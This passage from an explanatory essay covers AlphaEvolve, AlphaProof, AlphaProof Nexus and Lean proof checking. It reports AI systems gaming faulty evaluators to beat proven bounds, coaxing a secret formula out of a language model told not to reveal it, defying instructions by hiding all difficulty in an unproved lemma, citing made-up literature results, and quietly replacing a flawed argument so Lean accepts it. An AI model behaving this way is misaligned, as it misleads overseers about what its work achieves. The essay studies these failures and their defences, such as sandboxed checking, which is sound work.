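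Google's scheduler first finds the machines that can run a job, and the rule only ranks them. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. As with FunSearch's skeleton, human-written code guarantees a valid answer. Novikov and colleagues also preferred this short formula to a neural network because engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and debug it.

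The matrix multiplication task had a similar safeguard. It involved a kernel, which here means a small chip program for one heavy calculation, not the kernel of a proof assistant. AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel divides large matrices into smaller tiles, which affects the running time but not the product. The evaluator timed the kernel on real chips, and half of the matrix sizes that engineers had collected from users were kept out of the search for testing.

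The other two tasks were riskier, because an edit could make a chip or a program compute the wrong thing. During the FlashAttention search, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. This can miss faults that appear only on rare inputs, so experts examined the final version. Circuit designers also confirmed the circuit change. AlphaEvolve's contribution there was modest, because other design tools independently found the same simplification later in the process.

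Google did not have to trust Gemini for any of this, but its evidence for the scheduling rule is less general than the evidence for the matrix formula. The 0.7% figure describes Google's machines and workloads during the measurement period. Failure on unfamiliar cases is less of a risk for Google than for users of FunSearch's bin-packing rules, because Google uses the scheduling rule on its own workloads and can keep measuring the effect.

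### The study of 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, aimed to report every problem they had tried with AlphaEvolve, even briefly. FunSearch's developers had not done this. The 67 problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most cases AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution, and in several it found a better one.

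AlphaEvolve searched for the largest set of points on a 64 × 64 grid that contains no isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points and guessed that 112 were possible, but had failed to find such a set in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days. It fell well short when searching for a long sequence of plus and minus ones with a certain kind of balance, reaching a length of 380 when the longest possible is 1,160. It also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but this is only weak evidence that they are true.

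Success often depended on advice from people. For the 64 × 64 grid, the researchers told AlphaEvolve to expect a nearly symmetric pattern with most of its points near the edge. On another problem, it beat the record only after they gave it code for a known construction. They write that an expert in the subject always got much better results than a non-expert, although the check was the same for both.

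Setup could also take a long time. Georgiev and colleagues say preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system rewarded before it produced valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if a first version of an evaluator is quick to write but a good one sometimes takes much longer.

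Even when each test case is scored exactly, the scores may not support a general claim. A problem from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid while leaving one uncovered square in every row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve's programs were optimal for perfect squares but unreliable for other values of n.

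### Faulty evaluators and their repair

In several experiments, AlphaEvolve got high scores by exploiting an error in the evaluator. This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which was to find how large a certain ratio of integrals can be. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at selected points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, giving a score above 0.411, the upper bound that mathematicians had already proved. Georgiev and colleagues did not return to the problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, as they did for similar problems. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so a program can calculate it without sample points.

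A second case concerned networks of points joined by lines, called edges. The problem was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large network can contain if it has a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks. The evaluator plotted the two shares for each network, joined neighbouring plotted points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area meant a better score.

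The straight lines caused the error. A network can have half of all possible edges and no triangles, and another can have two thirds of the edges and 22.2% of the triangles. At 60% of the edges, the line between those two points gives 13.3% of the triangles, but every large network with that many edges has at least about 14.2%. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the true area as possible, and its score was soon better than the known optimum.

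Georgiev and colleagues used two facts about the true curve to repair the evaluator: the curve never falls as the share of edges rises, and its slope is never more than 3. From each plotted point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve must lie on or below all of these lines, so the area beneath them can't be smaller than the true area. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct solution.

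In the third case, the evaluator included a language model. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified a hidden mathematical function, partly by putting questions to a cheap language model that had been given the function. Georgiev and colleagues had instructed this model never to reveal the function, but AlphaEvolve found phrasings that sometimes made it repeat the whole formula. The best programs then specialised in getting it to do so quickly. The researchers responded by restricting the model to "yes" and "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model still gave many wrong answers, so the scores remained noisy.

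They also tried to prevent errors. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, AlphaEvolve could have exploited small numerical errors by making the cylinders almost parallel, so the evaluator required them to meet within a limited region. For a problem about polynomials, the evaluator tested a fairly coarse set of points during the search, and the authors tested the best results on a finer set afterwards. On another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that could make rounding errors with a slower one that used exact fractions.

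The integration and triangle errors were easy to notice because mathematicians already knew the answer, or a limit on it. On an open problem, a false record could look much like a real one. A surprising score can also be correct. For one problem about the roots of polynomials, the authors expected AlphaEvolve's examples to rule out everything outside a certain region, but the examples left some of that area open. The authors then realised they had overlooked a consequence of the roots adding up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities to match the larger region, and another mathematician has since proved both.

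### What later work did to the results

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices was the first with 48 multiplications that worked for complex numbers and could also be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues note that schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but could not be applied repeatedly in this way. Such schemes can use the rule that ab = ba, which holds for numbers but usually fails for matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had also reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic modulo 2.

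A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) gave a scheme that also takes 48 multiplications but needs only fractions, not complex numbers. It works in any number system that allows division by 2. Dumas also reduced the number of additions, which the score of 48 does not include.

*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) examines numerical accuracy, another property that AlphaEvolve's check did not cover. Two algebraically correct schemes can build up different amounts of rounding error when a computer runs them in floating-point arithmetic. Checking the 4,096 equations establishes that a scheme is correct, but not how fast or accurate it will be in practice.

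Other researchers soon overtook some of the white paper's records. On a problem that compares the sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve had raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and two later papers raised it to about 1.1731 with methods closer to the older mathematical ones. On a problem about functions combined with themselves, AlphaEvolve improved a bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, other mathematicians reached 0.9016, and Georgiev and colleagues then reached 0.961 by running AlphaEvolve again for longer. AlphaEvolve's earlier bounds are still true, because a better example doesn't invalidate a weaker one.

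*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source program that matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Its developers could make that comparison from the published scores, without access to AlphaEvolve.

### Use since 2025

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing Google's next generation of TPUs. They also credit it with helping to solve mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős and with improving lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern unavoidable patterns in large networks. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that any customer could use the system.

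Most of the other gains in the update are measured. AlphaEvolve cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and reduced unnecessary writing of data in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models. FM Logistic, a delivery company, used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. The update doesn't describe the tests behind these figures, so they are harder to assess than the scheduling result in the white paper.

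With AlphaEvolve's help, the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable plan for running an electricity grid rose from 14% to over 88%. Google's Pushmeet Kohli says AlphaEvolve demonstrated the potential to stabilise power grids "in simulations", which is weaker evidence than Google's measurements across its own data centres. The May update also lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among AlphaEvolve's uses, but gives no results or scoring method for them.

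## AlphaProof and machine-checked proof

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can get an exact score only when the answer is an object that a program can test, such as a set of points or a list of weights. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that most open problems in mathematics instead require a proof of a general statement. A program cannot test a claim about every whole number by checking each number, but it can check a proof of the claim step by step because the proof is finite. AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system that builds on it, search for proofs that Lean can check this way.

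### How Lean accepts a proof

In many programming languages, every expression has a type, such as number or text, and the computer rejects a program that uses one type where another is needed. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. To check a proof, the computer works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

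Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with a small theorem: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One proof of it in Lean is:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line is the formal statement. P and Q stand for any two claims, ∧ means "and", and h names the assumption that P and Q are both true. The conclusion, Q ∧ P, comes after the last single colon. The other three lines are *tactics*, commands that change the list of *goals*, which are the statements still to prove.

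| Line | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `theorem swap …` | States the theorem | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal into its two halves | Q; P |
| `exact h.2` | Proves Q with the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P with the first half of h | None |

The tactics build one expression, the *proof term*. Here it is the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩, a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. The kernel computes the pair's type, Q ∧ P, and accepts the proof because this type matches the statement. It would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, which has type P ∧ Q.

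The kernel checks only the finished term, so errors in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, according to the Lean documentation. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, or may produce a bad term that the kernel then rejects. Tactics can therefore be large and complicated programs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as containing only what it needs to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

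An unfinished proof can contain the word `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. If `sorry` replaced the last line of the example, no goals would remain, but P would have no proof. Lean records the gap as an axiom, a statement that a proof assumes. Users can list all the axioms behind a theorem, and a finished proof should need none beyond three standard ones.

This list matters because the gap may be in a different theorem. According to the Lean reference manual, the editor shows a double tick next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof relies on a lemma (a smaller result) that contains `sorry`. The kernel has correctly checked the step from the lemma to the theorem, but the theorem still depends on an unproved lemma.

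### Why the source does not matter

The kernel receives a statement, a proof term, and the definitions, theorems and axioms they use. Its check does not depend on who wrote the term, how many attempts failed first, or whether the author understood the argument. If the term has the right type, the statement follows from the axioms.

Two of AlphaProof's proofs show how little the style of a proof matters. The first solves a problem from the 2020 Mathematical Olympiad. Four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d add up to 1, and the task is to prove that

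(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

If all four numbers are 1/4, for example, the left side is 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, has two steps. It first takes a theorem about weighted averages from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which gives

aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

It then calls a tactic that looks for a way to combine known inequalities into the one it needs.

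A mathematician could follow that argument, but many of AlphaProof's proofs are much harder to read. Its solution to a university competition problem about an integral includes a separate case for there being no real numbers. A human marker might lose confidence in the author on reading this. The kernel accepts the proof because an unnecessary case doesn't invalidate a proof that also covers the necessary ones.

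A Lean file can run code while Lean is processing it, so a dishonest author could try to interfere with the check instead of proving the theorem. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, for which it recommends a tool called Comparator.

A person first writes the formal statement in a file that the author of the proof cannot change. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can affect. It accepts the proof only if three conditions hold:

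- The submission proves exactly the trusted statement, with the same definitions.
- It uses only permitted axioms, which excludes `sorry`.
- The kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it through again from the beginning.

No matter who produced the proof, users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the person who wrote the statement. A kernel can contain errors, but people can recheck a proof with a different one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second checker that can verify all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the original.

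Without formal proof, the work of checking grows with the number of submissions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a 2026 project in which four AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary language for ten unpublished problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Checking a new system's proofs would require the same effort again, whereas Comparator can check another Lean proof without referees.

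### How AlphaProof learned to find proofs

AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. The position is the current list of goals and assumptions, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. A neural network takes the position as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain in the proof. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its time on the lines of proof that look promising. This program adapts the search in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi.

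When a tactic splits a goal, as `constructor` does above, AlphaProof has to prove every part. It therefore estimates the difficulty of the whole goal by the number of steps in the longest branch, and its search prioritizes the part that looks hardest.

After the network's initial training on text and code, Hubert and colleagues trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired a position with the tactic a person had used there. The next stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trial and error. It required a very large supply of problems, but people had written relatively few in Lean.

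The researchers therefore trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. They started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. When a problem already had a trusted translation, they used AlphaProof to try to prove that each new translation was equivalent to it, and added those that passed to the training data. The model eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements, with many different translations of each problem.

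The main training loop then repeated three steps:

1. A program chose a statement and decided at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove it or disprove it. It favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time.
2. AlphaProof searched until it succeeded or reached a limit, which rose after each failure.
3. If Lean confirmed a proof or disproof, its steps became training examples for the network. Failed attempts did not.

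The loop used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Producing the formal statements took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can continue learning after it receives the question. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then trains on these and the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. They measured its effect on past non-geometry Olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

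| Method and average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These percentages are measured scores, although Lean checked every proof that they count.

### Mistranslated statements

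The translation model made many mistakes. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, expert reviewers judged 60% of its translations correct overall, but only a third of those in combinatorics. Many of the 80 million training statements must therefore have differed in meaning from the original problems.

Suppose the original problem is to prove that n² > n for every whole number n greater than 1. One translation might leave out the condition "greater than 1". The resulting statement is false, since 1² is not greater than 1, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. Another might write ≥ instead of >. That statement is true but easier, and AlphaProof can learn from proving it. In both cases Lean correctly checks the proof or disproof of the translated statement, so the network learns only from valid steps. These mistranslations mainly waste some computing, and the training program limits this by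 never returning to a statement that AlphaProof has disproved.

The same errors would be serious in a problem that someone wanted solved. The kernel would accept a proof that n² ≥ n, but that proof would not answer the question, because it leaves open whether the two sides can be equal. If the condition were missing, people might conclude from a correct disproof of the formal statement that the original claim was false.

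### The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The researchers had chosen manual translation after consulting the designated judges, who were mainly interested in whether AlphaProof could solve the formal versions.

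| Problem | Subject | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | Solved |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Solved |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved |

Writing the formal statements was sometimes difficult. After a day of work, the experts had still not expressed Problem 5 in Lean. In a separate experiment, the automatic translator produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

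Those three problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for instance, asks for which real numbers α the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers to each question. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. "All whole numbers" would be a wrong answer to Problem 1, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer is the even whole numbers.

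AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. A wrong answer that survived this stage could waste time, but it could not lead to an accepted solution, because a false statement that it was correct could not be proved. Gemini could therefore be useful even if most of its answers were wrong, as long as the right one was among them.

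Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under Olympiad rules and gave all four full points. Only five contestants had solved Problem 6.

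### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof's network learned mainly from competition problems. In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues applied a system with a different design, AlphaProof Nexus, to open research problems (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The system uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write Lean proofs, and can call on AlphaProof to help with smaller goals.

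The user supplies a Lean file that contains the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof and markers around the parts that the system may edit. The simplest version, the basic agent, works as follows:

1. Gemini reasons about the problem and edits the file.
2. Lean processes the new version and returns any error messages, which Gemini uses for its next edit.
3. At the end of the session, a separate tool checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof has not introduced forbidden axioms. If this check fails, the agent goes back to the previous version.
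4. If the file still contains `sorry`, Gemini adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file.

Several copies of this loop can run independently, and all of them stop when one finds a complete proof.

The full agent also lets Gemini send unfinished goals to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. It adds a shared database of partial proofs, or sketches, which the copies develop much as AlphaEvolve develops programs.

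An evolutionary search needs to know which candidates are better than others, but Lean only reports whether a proof is complete. Tsoukalas and colleagues filled this gap with a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. It compares up to seven sketches at a time and ranks them by how promising they look. From many such rankings, the system estimates a strength λ for each sketch and converts it into a rating like those of chess players:

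rating = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ.

A sketch with ten times the strength of another has a rating 400 points higher and would win a direct comparison about 91% of the time. The search usually continues from highly rated sketches but gives some preference to those it has rarely tried.

These ratings come from a language model and may be wrong. A bad rating can misdirect the search, but it does not affect whether a proof is accepted. AlphaEvolve lacks this protection when users add a model's grades to their scores, because the grades can then affect which program wins.

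### Open problems solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open questions. Volunteers had translated many of them into Lean by February 2026, and Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 available statements. It solved nine. Experts then compared each solved statement with the original question, and the run led to corrections to two of the problems.

One of the nine comes from a question that Erdős and András Sárközy asked in 1970. They wanted an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. To keep the set from being too sparse, they also required it to contain at least some fixed multiple of √N members up to any large number N. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks, each with its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of that block's prime, and every number in a later block leaves a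 remainder of 1 when divided by it.

Suppose that a, from some block, divides b + c. If one or both of b and c are in later blocks, b + c leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by a's prime, so it cannot be a multiple of a. If all three are in the same block, they are so close together that b + c would have to equal 2a. That would put a halfway between b and c, which is impossible because the agent chose the numbers in each block so that no three are evenly spaced.

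The figure of nine counts formal statements, some of which are parts or variants of the same problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, and Adamczewski give a stricter count, in which the nine statements come from seven problems and the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. The 1970 problem remains open because its third part is unsolved. All nine proofs are valid, but the headline figure also depends on how people match statements to problems, which Lean does not check.

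The second test used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public collection of number sequences and conjectures about them. Gemini chose the conjectures and translated them into Lean, which gave 492 statements. The agent proved 44 that reviewers found to be correctly translated and not already known. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that general language models with a few simple tools soon resolved 147 of the same conjectures, at up to $50 per attempt. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention before.

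Each solution to an Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in model use. That figure excludes the 344 unsuccessful searches, which were needed to find out which problems the agent could solve.

Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried simpler agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent, without AlphaProof or the shared database, also solved all nine. It was cheaper than the full agent on most of the problems, but on two of the harder ones the full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much. Neither AlphaProof by itself nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. The researchers attribute the basic agent's success to better language models and to the feedback from Lean.

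The comparison shows that these results did not depend on one elaborate system. However, it covers only problems the full agent had already solved, so it does not show how the basic agent would have done on all 353.

In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom reported a test on 68 open statements, which Bloom had chosen for their difficulty and interest. Five models each had one attempt per statement, with a limit of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the five results disproves a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931.

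Lean had already confirmed these proofs when the paper appeared, but mathematicians were still working to understand them. One of the proofs is about colouring the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In the networks it covers, two colours are enough for every finite part once a few lines are removed from that part. The proof shows that if the number of lines that must be removed grows slowly enough with the size of the part, three colours are enough for the whole network. The argument seems to give a specific rate of growth, but the formal statement is only that a suitable rate exists. Lean confirmed this weaker claim, so people have to check the stronger one separately.

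### Failed attempts and the need to check every step

Tsoukalas and colleagues also found two common faults in the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of the problems that the full agent failed to solve.

In many sketches, the agent moved the whole difficulty into one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` as its proof. The rest of the file derived the theorem from that lemma. Lean could confirm every line of the derivation, but the sketch was no closer to a proof, because the lemma was as hard as the original problem. The agent kept doing this even when instructed not to.

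In other sketches, the agent left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature, but the researchers found that the agent had made up these results.

A busy referee might well accept either kind of sketch. Mathematicians routinely cite earlier theorems without proving them again, and a long argument with one gap can look almost finished. The models that rated the sketches had instructions to penalise any that left the central idea unproved, but these sketches still got the highest ratings for their problems, perhaps partly because the search had found nothing better. None of them passed Lean's final check, which fails if a proof contains even one `sorry`.

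Checking every step can also reveal errors that nobody suspects. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how its authors used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to turn a draft proof from ChatGPT into Lean. They noticed that the draft was wrong only after Aristotle had finished. It relied on a rule that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but did not always do so. They were puzzled, because Lean had accepted the formal proof. When they translated that proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked, and they used the new rule in their paper.

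This strictness means Lean can also reject correct arguments. A proof may depend on a well-known theorem that is not yet in Mathlib, so the author has to prove that theorem too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may therefore underestimate the models' mathematical ability. Gaps in the library can even prevent people from stating a problem. In 2024 Mathlib lacked so many concepts in Olympiad geometry that Hubert and colleagues left Problem 4 to AlphaGeometry 2.

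## Whether the formal statement or evaluator says what people meant

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, and Comparator prevents whoever writes the proof from changing that statement. Neither tests whether the statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. A statement that doesn't match, like the mistranslated ones in AlphaProof's training, is a *misformalization*. An evaluator can also fail to measure what its author intended, because it scores only what the author wrote into it.

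### Why a checker cannot test its own specification

A checker works from a *specification*, a written description of what counts as success. For a Lean proof, the specification is the formal statement and the definitions it uses. For FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, it is the evaluator. A program could test a specification only by comparing it with another description of what people wanted, which a person would also have to write. So at some point a person has to judge whether a written description matches what people meant.

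*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a small example of a formal statement that differs from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. In the post's Lean version, a, b and c range over ℕ, which in Lean includes 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement and would reject only an attempted proof.

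True misformalizations cause more trouble because a system can prove them. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes someone who wants to state that 3/2 = 1.5 but forgets to tell Lean not to treat 3 and 2 as whole numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which has a valid proof. The paper lists five common kinds of misformalization, which the simple cases below illustrate.

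| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong definition | Defining a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, which lets in 1 |
| Missing or extra assumption | Leaving "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Different goal | Proving a special case in place of the general theorem |
| Wrong order of "every" and "some" | Writing "some number is larger than every number" for "every number has a larger one" |
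| Unintended type of number | 3/2 = 1 |

Wrong definitions were the most common fault in an earlier analysis of 150 failed translations, which Yanahama and Sannai cite.

An evaluator can have the same kind of fault. Suppose a programmer wants cap sets but writes an evaluator that checks only for ordinary straight lines, which do not wrap round the edges of the grid. On a 3-by-3 grid, it would accept the six points left after removing (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), since no three lie on a straight line. But the six include (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), which form a line when the grid wraps round, because their coordinates add up to 0 modulo 3 in both positions. The largest real cap set in two dimensions has four points. The evaluator would have no bug as a test for straight lines, but that is the wrong test for cap sets.

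When an evaluator measures a score, the choice of test cases is also part of the specification. The evaluator for FunSearch's Weibull rule counted the containers correctly, but its test lists were not typical of those a user might have.

### Two problems with unclear wording

AlphaProof Nexus solved problem 125 in the catalogue of Erdős's questions twice, because the first formal version turned out to have the wrong meaning. The problem dates from 1996 and involves two sets of whole numbers, A and B. A contains the numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1, and begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. B follows the same rule in base 4, and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21. The set A + B contains every sum of a member of A and a member of B. The question was whether A + B has positive density, which roughly means that it contains a substantial share of all whole numbers.

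At first nothing is missing. Every number from 0 to 61 is in A + B, but 62 and 63 are not. A has no members between 40 and 81, and B has none between 21 and 64, so the sums reach 40 + 21 = 61 and then jump to 64. Larger gaps appear further on. The largest member of A below 3ᵐ is about half of 3ᵐ, and the largest member of B below 4ᵏ is about a third of 4ᵏ. When both powers are close to the same number X, the sums stop near

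X/2 + X/3 = 5X/6,

and nearly all of the last sixth before X is empty.

Let d(N) be the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to a set. Mathematicians use "density" for at least three things:

- The *natural density* is the value that d(N) settles towards as N grows. Some sets have none, because d(N) never settles.
- The *lower density* is the lowest value that d(N) keeps coming close to, however large N gets.
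- The *upper density* is the highest such value.

The positive integers whose first digit is 1 have a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no natural density. They make up 111 of the first 999 integers, or 11%, and 1,111 of the first 1,999, or 56%, and their share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as the range grows.

The first formal version of problem 125 used natural density. Under that version, the answer "no" is correct if the share of numbers in A + B shrinks to zero, or if it keeps swinging between, say, 20% and 60%. The agent found a proof for this looser reading. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the wording of the problem then changed to "lower density". To justify "no" under the new wording, the agent had to show that the share comes arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily large sizes. It proved this by induction, using powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly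 equal. The theorem does not determine how high the share rises at other sizes, which is a question about the upper density.

Carefully comparing the Lean code with the English would not have exposed this fault, because the English sentence used only the word "density". A fixed rule for translating that word would not have helped either, because its intended meaning varies between problems. In the first part of problem 741, which was corrected as a result of the same run, it meant upper density.

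Tsoukalas and colleagues had a similar experience with problem 57 on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. It asks whether two differently defined spaces of functions are the same. The functions assign a number to each element of an Abelian group, a set with a kind of addition in which order does not matter. The agent solved it for functions with real values. Green then told the researchers that the intended challenge was the version with complex numbers, which include the real numbers and many others.

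The agent could not immediately solve the intended version. A numerical search with approximate arithmetic suggested that the two spaces differ for the group with three elements. The researchers wrote a new formal statement about whether this example disproves the conjecture, and the agent proved that it does. The search could be approximate because Lean checked the example exactly. But the correction that made the result worthwhile came from a conversation with the person who had posed the problem.

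### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

When a paper comes with Lean code, its written proof can differ from the formal one even if both reach the same theorem. A 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, concerns this difference.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean repository in September 2026. The repository's description, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives two formal results. In both, for every positive viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flowing), there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. One result is for infinite space and considers only solutions whose energy stays within a fixed limit, and the other is for a space that repeats in every direction. They correspond to alternatives C and D in the official description of the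 Millennium Prize problem.

The formal statements therefore follow an official text, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of "the Navier-Stokes problem" mean the version without an outside force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. Even a question that experts carefully prepared can differ from what people usually mean.

The dispute is about the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the manuscript's proof is correct. They argue that the Lean code gives no assurance about that proof, because the AI that produced the code was free to change the argument until Lean accepted it.

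They demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that begins from the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for it in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

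They then compare two estimates in the Navier–Stokes manuscript with the Lean code. The first is for an equation whose solution is a sum of waves. It bounds the solution and its first m derivatives using the derivatives of another function, F. The manuscript's version requires m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

This difference looks harmless. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its component at frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation multiplies this bound by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3. The sum of |k|^−3 over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough, as the manuscript claims. The Lean proof uses |k|^−4 instead, so it needs a fifth. The functions it applies to have derivatives of every order, so this extra requirement did not stop the formal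 proof from reaching the theorem.

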